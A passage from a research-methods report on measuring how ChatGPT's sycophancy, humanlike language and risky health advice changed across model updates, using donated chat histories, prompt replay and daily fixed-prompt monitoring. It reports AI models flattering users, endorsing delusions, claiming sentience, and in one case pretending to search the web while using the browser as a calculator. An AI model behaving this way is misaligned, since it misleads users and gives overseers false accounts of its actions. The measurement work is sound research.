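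The test assumes that ChatGPT was not updated on the placebo dates. But ChatGPT changes so often that some of these dates will coincide with unannounced updates, which make a real effect look less unusual. If many archives show a jump on the same placebo date, an unannounced update may be the cause. Researchers should choose placebo dates that fall on the same days of the week as the updates being tested and avoid holidays, since people's requests vary by weekday and change on holidays.

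### Did the model make ChatGPT more humanlike?

Karnam and colleagues argue that the rise in humanlike language in ChatGPT's messages, from about 30% to around 60%, came from the model rather than from users' behaviour. Most of the rise came after mid-2024, while the rate in users' messages stayed between 20% and 30%.

The steady rate among users only weakly supports this conclusion, because the researchers counted different signs for users and for ChatGPT. The users' signs included politeness, slang and addressing ChatGPT as "you", which appeared in 71.7% of the positive messages, while ChatGPT's included first-person pronouns and expressions of feeling. The bookkeeper could go from "Can you explain this tax rule?" to "Can you help me talk to my sister?" without changing the users' rate, although the second question invites a more personal reply. People in the four-country study did become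 more expressive, so such a change is plausible.

The published figures nevertheless suggest that these shifts were too small to explain most of the rise:

- **Companion use** rose by only 3.4 points as a share of the average donor's turns. It could add at most that much, even if every additional companion reply was humanlike and none of the replies it displaced were.
- **Topics** had similar rates of humanlike language, so a change in topics should have little effect. Roleplay could be an exception, because the annotator model may have counted an invented character's "I" as ChatGPT's own. The share of roleplay conversations was 186% larger with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5. If it rose from 2.4% to 7%, it could add at most 4.6 points, or more if roleplay conversations were unusually long.
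- **Voice** was rare. Users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of audio turns, 13.7% of other turns and 14.2% of all turns. These figures imply that only about 2% of turns were spoken.

Even together, these effects fall well short of 30 points, so changes to the model remain the most likely main cause. The effect of accumulated context can't be calculated from these figures. ChatGPT may have become more personal partly because it had more notes about its users. The changing mix of donors could also have contributed.

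The model and the users may have influenced each other too. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns where ChatGPT used humanlike language and 20% of other turns. Warm replies may encourage people to share more, which may in turn draw warmer replies. An update could start this cycle, and users' new behaviour would then account for part of the rise.

The timing only partly fits the switch to GPT-4o in May 2024. A single change of model should produce a sudden jump, but the rate kept rising until the end of the data. Later updates or growing memories could explain the continued rise. A stronger test would compare ChatGPT's first replies to similar opening messages from the same donors just before and after 13 May 2024.

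### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. A small group of users had tried the new version before its release and seemed to like it.

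The dates below come from OpenAI's longer account and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which reports that free users got the old version back first.

| Dates in 2025 | What donors' GPT-4o replies came from |
|---|---|
| Until 23 April | The earlier version, except for the small test group |
| 24–25 April | Either version, as the update reached more users |
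| 26–27 April | The flattering version, with a new system prompt from late on the 27th |
| 28–29 April | Either version, as OpenAI restored the earlier one |
| From 30 April | The earlier version |

All these replies probably have the label gpt-4o, so researchers would have to use the dates to tell the model versions apart. They should find that flattery rises for a few days and then returns to its previous level. This temporary rise is better evidence of a model update than a lasting increase would be, because users are unlikely to learn a habit on Friday and lose it by Wednesday, and stored memories don't normally disappear after a weekend.

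The flattering version was live for only two full days, a Saturday and Sunday. People may ask more personal questions at weekends, so comparing those days with the preceding weekdays could exaggerate the version's effect. The previous weekend is also a poor comparison because it was Easter. Researchers could instead use the weekends of 5–6 and 12–13 April and 3–4 and 10–11 May.

A single donor's archive would contain almost no evidence of the update's effect. InVivoGPT's donors averaged about 3.9 turns a day, or 7.7 in a weekend. If 20% of replies are normally flattering and the update raised this to 30%, the average donor would see about one more flattering reply than usual over a weekend.

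To detect the update across many donors, researchers can estimate how many replies they need from the weekend of 26–27 April:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/4 + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The usual rate of flattery is p₁, and the rate during the update is p₂. The 4 comes from the four comparison weekends, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

This formula is for independent replies, but replies to one person over a weekend resemble each other. Suppose half of the donors use ChatGPT that weekend and receive about 15 replies each, and replies to the same donor have a correlation of 0.1. The researchers then need 2.4 times as many replies (1 + 14 × 0.1). OpenAI published no figure for the size of the increase, so the table includes three possible sizes, all starting from a usual rate of 20%. The last column is based on a recall of 0.78 and a specificity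 of 0.85.

| True rise in flattery | Replies from the weekend, perfect labels | Donors, perfect labels | Donors, imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 470 | 60 | 170 |
| 5 points | 1,700 | 220 | 650 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 1,300 | 3,900 |

A study with 300 donors as active as InVivoGPT's could probably detect a ten-point rise if nearly all their histories included April 2025. With imperfect labels, it would probably miss a five-point rise. In practice, a study would need more donors than these estimates suggest, because a few heavy users supply a large share of the replies.

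Researchers would need to measure more than praise, because a codebook that counts only compliments could miss the most important replies. According to OpenAI, the update also made GPT-4o validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

### Health advice from successive models

In the donated health conversations of *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the high-risk share rose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 from 10.9% to 28.9% in India, 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil, 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria and 22.2% to 37.1% in Pakistan. Within each country, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same rate, so there is little sign of a large change when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2, the rate was only 13.8% in India and 10.0% in Nigeria, but some countries had very few conversations with it.

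Comparing the same users across models is more useful because it rules out differences between users as an explanation. Among the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, the high-risk share rose from 19.0% with GPT-5 to 27.8% with GPT-5.1. But most of them probably used GPT-5.1 later, so longer use of the chatbot and accumulated context could also have contributed to the rise.

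Longer conversations could also have contributed, because each conversation is scored by its riskiest reply. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being high-risk, going from four replies to six raises the chance of a high-risk rating from 19% to 26%, which would account for most of the difference between the two models. Researchers could test this by comparing only the first reply in each conversation and using only conversations from the weeks around the switch.

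High-risk rates were higher for the smaller "mini" models than for the full versions. They ranged from 30.1% to 40.6% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19.0% to 24.3% for GPT-5. The researchers note that people who end up with a mini model are self-selected. Someone who reaches a usage limit while worrying about a symptom, for example, may ask riskier questions than someone with a quick query about vitamins.

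### Accumulated context as a third cause

Controlling for date and model label does not remove the effect of accumulated context. A user with 40 stored memories and a new user with none can send the same question to the same model on the same day and receive different answers.

Context usually grows with tenure. If it grows steadily, the regression absorbs its effect into the sum m + u, and a researcher may mistake it for a model trend or for learning. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of context, because some people turn memory off or delete entries, while others accumulate dozens of memories in a few weeks.

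A model update can also change how the assistant uses old memories. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of memory. OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. If a new version draws on memories more often, flattery could jump on the release date, especially for users with the most memories. Researchers could correctly identify the update as the trigger from the date, but the size of the jump would depend on what each user had stored.

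Existing donation studies offer little evidence about the size of this effect. In the health study, giving the judge model a profile of the user raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. But the judge rated the same replies with more information, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT answered differently because of its memories.

Dated memory entries in ChatGPT archives show researchers how many memories each donor had on the day of an update. Researchers can then check whether flattery rose more for donors with many memories than for donors with few. Heavy users and people who discuss their feelings tend to have more memories, so researchers need to compare donors with similar activity and requests. Donors who had turned memory off are useful too, although they may have done so because they disliked personal replies. Researchers can hold the stored context constant only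 by sending the prompts again themselves.

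## Re-running donated prompts on fixed model versions

In replay, researchers resend donated prompts to model versions they choose and compare the replies. An archive contains only the old model's replies to early prompts and the new model's replies to late ones, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of the model and the user from histories alone. Replay adds the old model's replies to late prompts and the new model's replies to early ones.

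### How a replay works

Researchers need fixed versions, which are dated copies of a model that the provider undertakes not to change. One example is gpt-4o-2024-11-20. With two such versions, a study of flattery would go like this:

1. Sample the same number of prompts from each donor's early and late months, and keep the messages that preceded each prompt.
2. Send each prompt with its context to both versions several times, always in a new session and with the same settings.
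3. Remove the model names, shuffle the replies and label them with the codebook.
4. For each prompt, subtract the old version's rate of flattery from the new version's. Average these differences for each donor, then across donors.

Suppose each version answers the bookkeeper's question "Is this email too harsh?" five times. The old version flatters her once and the new one three times, a difference of 40 percentage points. Five replies per version are too few to prove anything about this prompt, but the average difference over hundreds of prompts can be precise. Her growing experience can't explain that difference, because both versions received the same prompts.

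Researchers with a limited budget have to choose between more prompts and more replies to each. If prompts are independent, the standard error of the average difference is:

√[(v + w/k) / n]

Here n is the number of prompts, k is the number of replies from each version to each prompt, v is the variance of the true difference between the versions across prompts, and w is the chance variance in a single pair of replies. If v is 0.04 and w is 0.3, sending 1,000 prompts once to each version gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Sending 200 prompts five times to each version uses the same total of 2,000 replies and gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Using more prompts therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average difference, but repeated replies help researchers see which kinds of request the versions answer differently.

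### Splitting a rise between the model and the prompts

Suppose a replay produces these rates of flattery:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Early prompts | 20% | 30% |
| Late prompts | 28% | 42% |

From early prompts on the old model to late prompts on the new one, flattery rises by 22 points. Taking the first cell as the baseline, researchers can split the rise into three parts:

- The model part is 10 points (30 − 20), the effect of changing the model while keeping the early prompts.
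- The prompt part is 8 points (28 − 20), the effect of changing the prompts while keeping the old model.
- The interaction is the remaining 4 points (42 − 30 − 28 + 20). The new model adds 14 points on late prompts but only 10 on early ones.

The interaction might arise because the bookkeeper now sends drafts of her own letters, and the new model praises people's writing especially often. Those 4 points required both the new model and the new habit.

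Using the last cell as the baseline changes the split. The model accounts for 14 points on late prompts (42 − 28), and the prompts account for 12 on the new model (42 − 30). These add up to 26, so the interaction becomes −4. A paper could therefore correctly attribute either 45% or 64% of the rise to the model, depending on the baseline. Averaging the two baselines gives 12 points for the model and 10 for the prompts, but this is a convention for dividing up the interaction. Researchers should publish all four rates so that readers can see how much the split depends on the baseline.

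The prompt part also isn't a pure measure of user adaptation, because it includes any new habits that a warmer model encouraged.

Researchers should collect the responses for all four cells within the same few days, sending the requests in random order, so that they don't mistake a change in the service for an effect of the prompts.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed donated transcripts from 18 people to test 16 models. The transcripts came from logs that were selected for harm and used in the earlier study of delusional spirals. The researchers cut them into windows of up to 20 messages and looked for windows with a high rate of one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Eight team members reviewed the candidates and kept 589 different windows.

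For each user message in a window, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers did not add these replies to the conversation, so every model answered the same inputs. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. In an earlier check, it had agreed with the majority of human annotators on 79.8% of labels, with a kappa of 0.51. One pass over all the windows with GPT-4o cost about $100, including the judging.

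| Share of replies with the behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Original transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 32.3% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 86.2% |
| Sycophantic | About 21% | 35.5% | About 21% | 62.2% |
| Discourages harm | 13.2% | About 22% | 63.2% | 25.0% |

The rate of delusional behaviour rose by 18 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then fell by 35 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Both differences remained clear when the researchers resampled participants and their conversations. Because the users' messages were identical, this is good evidence that the versions behave differently. Newer models were not consistently better or worse, and results for other companies' models were similarly mixed. Sycophancy was about the same in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-4 Turbo, so a study comparing only those two would have missed the rise in between.

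*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no steady trend either. It tested 54 models from eight companies with 60 standard opening messages, each leaning towards one option in a decision task, and sycophancy did not clearly increase with newer models.

The last column of the table is easy to misread. All the tested models, including GPT-4o, showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original transcripts, although GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had chosen windows in which the behaviour was common. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of its replies to some kind of message, and researchers keep only the messages where it did. All the original replies then contain flattery, but when the researchers re-run the same model on those messages, only about 30% of the new replies do.

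Delusional behaviour was 71 points lower in GPT-5.4's replies than in the original transcripts, about twice the drop measured against the rerun GPT-4o. Hidden instructions, memory and different versions of GPT-4o may also have contributed to the difference between these two results. A replay should therefore compare models using only newly generated replies, and use the donor's original replies only to check how closely the replay reproduces the product.

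The researchers acknowledge other limits besides the small, unrepresentative sample. The test had no memory system. The software that removed names sometimes inserted full names with professional titles, which could have revealed to a model that it was being tested. Each model answered each prompt only once. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether its data are available, so anyone hoping to reuse them should ask first.

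### When another model wrote the earlier replies

The main limit of replay is that the tested model continues a conversation it didn't write. If GPT-4o has told someone in nine replies that he has discovered a new physics, GPT-5.4 has to answer his tenth message with those replies in its context. If GPT-5.4 had handled the whole conversation, it might have objected at the start, and the conversation might never have reached that point.

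DelusionEval found that putting 350 more messages from the original conversation before the window raised GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The added messages came from both the user and the original chatbot, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot's replies.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a chatbot's earlier replies. They took five real role-playing conversations, kept every user message and rewrote the chatbot's replies to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version. Compared with the original history, the better one raised the models' average quality score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13. These effects are modest and come from only five conversations.

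OpenAI has tested a replay method on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. After the release, they compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they replayed both its own conversations and those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which let them separate two sources of error. Using GPT-5.2's conversations would, on its own, have made the worst prediction wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

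Differences between the test setup and the live product caused the largest errors. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Outside researchers lack OpenAI's access to its models, instructions and tools, so they should expect to reproduce the product less well. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, and another model's earlier replies may distort results more when the two models are less alike, such as when Claude continues a conversation by GPT-4o.

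Borrowed replies can also distort the two-by-two split. The late prompts include replies from the newer, more flattering model. If the old model imitates their tone, its flattery rate on late prompts rises, and the 8 points attributed to prompts include some flattery that came from the new model.

Opening messages avoid this problem because no reply precedes them. They should be the main test, with longer conversations tested separately. But replaying opening messages can't show whether a model becomes more flattering as a chat goes on.

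Another option is a simulated user who reacts to what each model writes. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate simulator for each of five people on that person's messages. An AI judge was asked to pick the human message from pairs of one human and one simulated message. It picked the trained simulator's message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulated message came from an ordinary model instructed to play a user, the judge picked it only 18% of the time. But a simulated user writes different messages to each model, so the comparison no longer holds the user's words constant.

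### Retired models and names that move

Researchers can replay prompts only on versions they can still access. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 is unavailable, because OpenAI's last dated copy of GPT-4o predates it. A team that expects to study a current model later should run a standard set of prompts on it now and store the replies. Open-weight models don't have this problem, but few donated chats came from them.

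A model name that ends in "latest" doesn't identify a fixed version. OpenAI's documentation describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues used this name when they saw GPT-5's results reverse between August and October 2025. A replay that uses such a name tests whichever version is current that day, and nobody can repeat it later.

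### Differences between the API and the app

Most replays use the API, the programmers' route to a model, but donors used the app. The resulting error doesn't always cancel when researchers compare two versions, because the API can change their scores by different amounts, as figures from Kirgis and colleagues show. The table gives average scores per turn for harmful behaviours overall and for two specific ones.

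| Behaviour | API: GPT-4o to GPT-5 | App: GPT-4o to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 to 1.95 | 7.40 to 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 to 1.02 | 3.57 to 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 to 0.77 | 1.66 to 0.78 |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by 10.8 points when tested through the API, but by only 5.1 in the app, which is what donors saw. Replaying prompts through the API would therefore have shown the right direction of change but about twice its actual size. The two results were closer for sycophancy alone (1.2 against 0.9), so the error depends on the behaviour being measured. These figures are rough because each group had only 14 conversations.

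For GPT-4o, the gap between the API and the app in reinforcing delusions was widest at the start of conversations and had closed after about 15 turns. This is a problem for researchers who replay only opening messages to avoid including replies the tested model didn't write, because the API may differ most from the app at that point.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on a larger scale in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the API and five times through the website. They submitted each question to both within seconds of each other, so that the model wouldn't be updated in between. Across nine tests, most of them of general ability, accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the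 gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

They then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and changing the sampling and reasoning settings. Some of these changes shifted the results, but they didn't reliably close the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't reveal whether the website and the API use exactly the same model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health advice, likewise warns that researchers using the API can't fully recreate the consumer chatbot.

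As a compromise, teams can run the full replay through the API and repeat a random sample of it in the app, for versions the app still offers. If the difference between versions is similar in both, the API results are more credible. Wang and colleagues have published a tool that sends prompts through the chatbots' websites, but they sent at most 150 questions every three hours to stay within usage limits. Teams should also check whether the provider's terms allow automated use.

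Researchers can restore some of the donor's accumulated context when they replay a prompt. ChatGPT archives often contain dated memory entries and custom instructions, which researchers can place before the prompt. Suppose 20% of replies to the bookkeeper's question contain flattery without her stored notes and 35% do with them, using the same model version on the same day. The notes then account for the 15-point difference. The real product may select and word its memories differently, so the difference estimates the effect such notes can have, which may not match their exact effect in her account.

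Researchers can't replay some prompts, because the export may lack a file the donor uploaded or the answer may have depended on that day's search results. DelusionEval and OpenAI's study both excluded conversations that relied on files. Researchers should report how many prompts they exclude from each period, because if donors send more attachments in 2026 than in 2024, a larger share of their 2026 prompts will be excluded.

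### Does the donor's consent cover a replay?

A donor who agreed to let researchers analyse her chats may not expect them to send her words to chatbots again. When researchers use a model to label chats, they usually send them to one company, under terms they have checked. To re-run a prompt, they might send the same chat to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, several times each, and the donor may never have dealt with two of them. They may also send the messages before the prompt, including anything private she wrote there, such as details about her sister.

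If the consent form names only the company whose model labels the chats, researchers should ask participants for permission before replaying the chats on another company's model. A form that permits "analysis with AI tools" is harder to interpret, and an ethics board should decide whether it covers replay. New studies can avoid the problem by including a separate consent question about replay that lists the companies and lets people decline without leaving the study.

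Replay makes review easier for donors because it might need only 20 prompts from each person, which take a few minutes to read. Researchers can show each donor the exact text they plan to send and let her remove or reword it. As with whole chats, they should record how many prompts donors remove. If a donor rewords a prompt, every model version must receive the new wording.

Public prompts can replace some of the donated ones. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on each of three GPT-5 models. Their estimates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Predictions from the WildChat replay about which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time. Public prompts are useful where donors refuse a replay, but the WildChat prompts in that test dated from 2023 and 2024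 and don't represent what donors ask in 2026.

### Sending the same prompts every day

Researchers can re-run donated prompts only on model versions they already know about. To find out when a consumer chatbot changes, they can send it the same set of prompts every day and watch for a sudden shift in the answers.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, and to give a confidence level and a short comment for each. He did this twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, using the consumer websites and starting a temporary chat each time.

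Mistral's assistant changed in a single step on 27 September. Its comments on the presidents' actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Comments were longer and confidence was lower on every day after the change than on any day before it. Almost the only visible change on the website was that the incognito mode had become "Temporary chat". Mistral mentioned a move to a new system in its release notes, but it moved accounts in phases from 14 September, so the date of the change for any one user couldn't be determined from the notes alone.

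Two changes in Claude were harder to see. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and was less confident. That episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but Vasilyev doesn't know its cause. Anthropic's published instructions for Opus 5 didn't change during the month. A donated Claude history would probably show no sign of either episode, since Claude's exports appear to have no model labels.

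Vasilyev checked the Sonnet result with a permutation test. There are 475,020 ways to pick 6 days out of 29, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them gave a difference in comment length as large as the observed one. The test treats the days as interchangeable, so a slow trend or a run of similar days could make an ordinary difference look significant.

When researchers don't know the date of a change in advance, their test has to account for the search for it. They can split the record at every possible day, find the largest difference between the two sides, then shuffle the days and repeat the search thousands of times. If shuffled records rarely produce a break as large as the one in the original record, chance is an unlikely explanation.

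Small differences in the prompts can hide a change in the model. Vasilyev put the items in a new order each day, which is most likely why answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. A monitoring study should keep the text and order the same, or use the same set of random orders every day.

### Dating updates for use with donated histories

For a study of flattery, the daily prompts should resemble what donors send, such as drafts, personal worries and false claims. Researchers could also use one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used. They would take posts by people asking whether they behaved badly, pair each post with a version in which the moral positions are reversed, and count how often the model sides with the writer both times. They don't have to decide who was right, because a model that sides with the writer in both versions is probably just agreeing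 with whoever is asking.

Such a record can reveal brief changes that donated histories would show only with many donors. Suppose researchers send 100 prompts a day, and an update like the one in April 2025 raises the share of flattering replies from 20% to 30% for two days. If every reply were labelled correctly, the increase compared with the previous two weeks would be about three times its standard error.

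Once a break appears in the record, researchers can compare donated replies from just before and just after it. The date comes from outside the archives, so they haven't picked it to maximise the jump in the donors' data. If flattery jumps in both the record and the archives, a change to the service is a much better explanation than user adaptation, since nobody adapted the fixed prompts. If it jumps only in the archives, the cause may be something the temporary chats exclude, such as a new way of using memories.

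Monitoring one account shows only when the system changed for that account. Some Mistral users probably got the new system almost two weeks before Vasilyev did, so splitting the donated histories at 27 September would attribute some of the new system's replies to the old one. Researchers should monitor free and paid accounts in the countries where their donors live, and exclude replies from the days between the first account's change and the last one's.

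A fixed-prompt record begins only when the prompts are first sent, so a team that plans to collect histories in 2027 should start sending them now and keep every reply in full.
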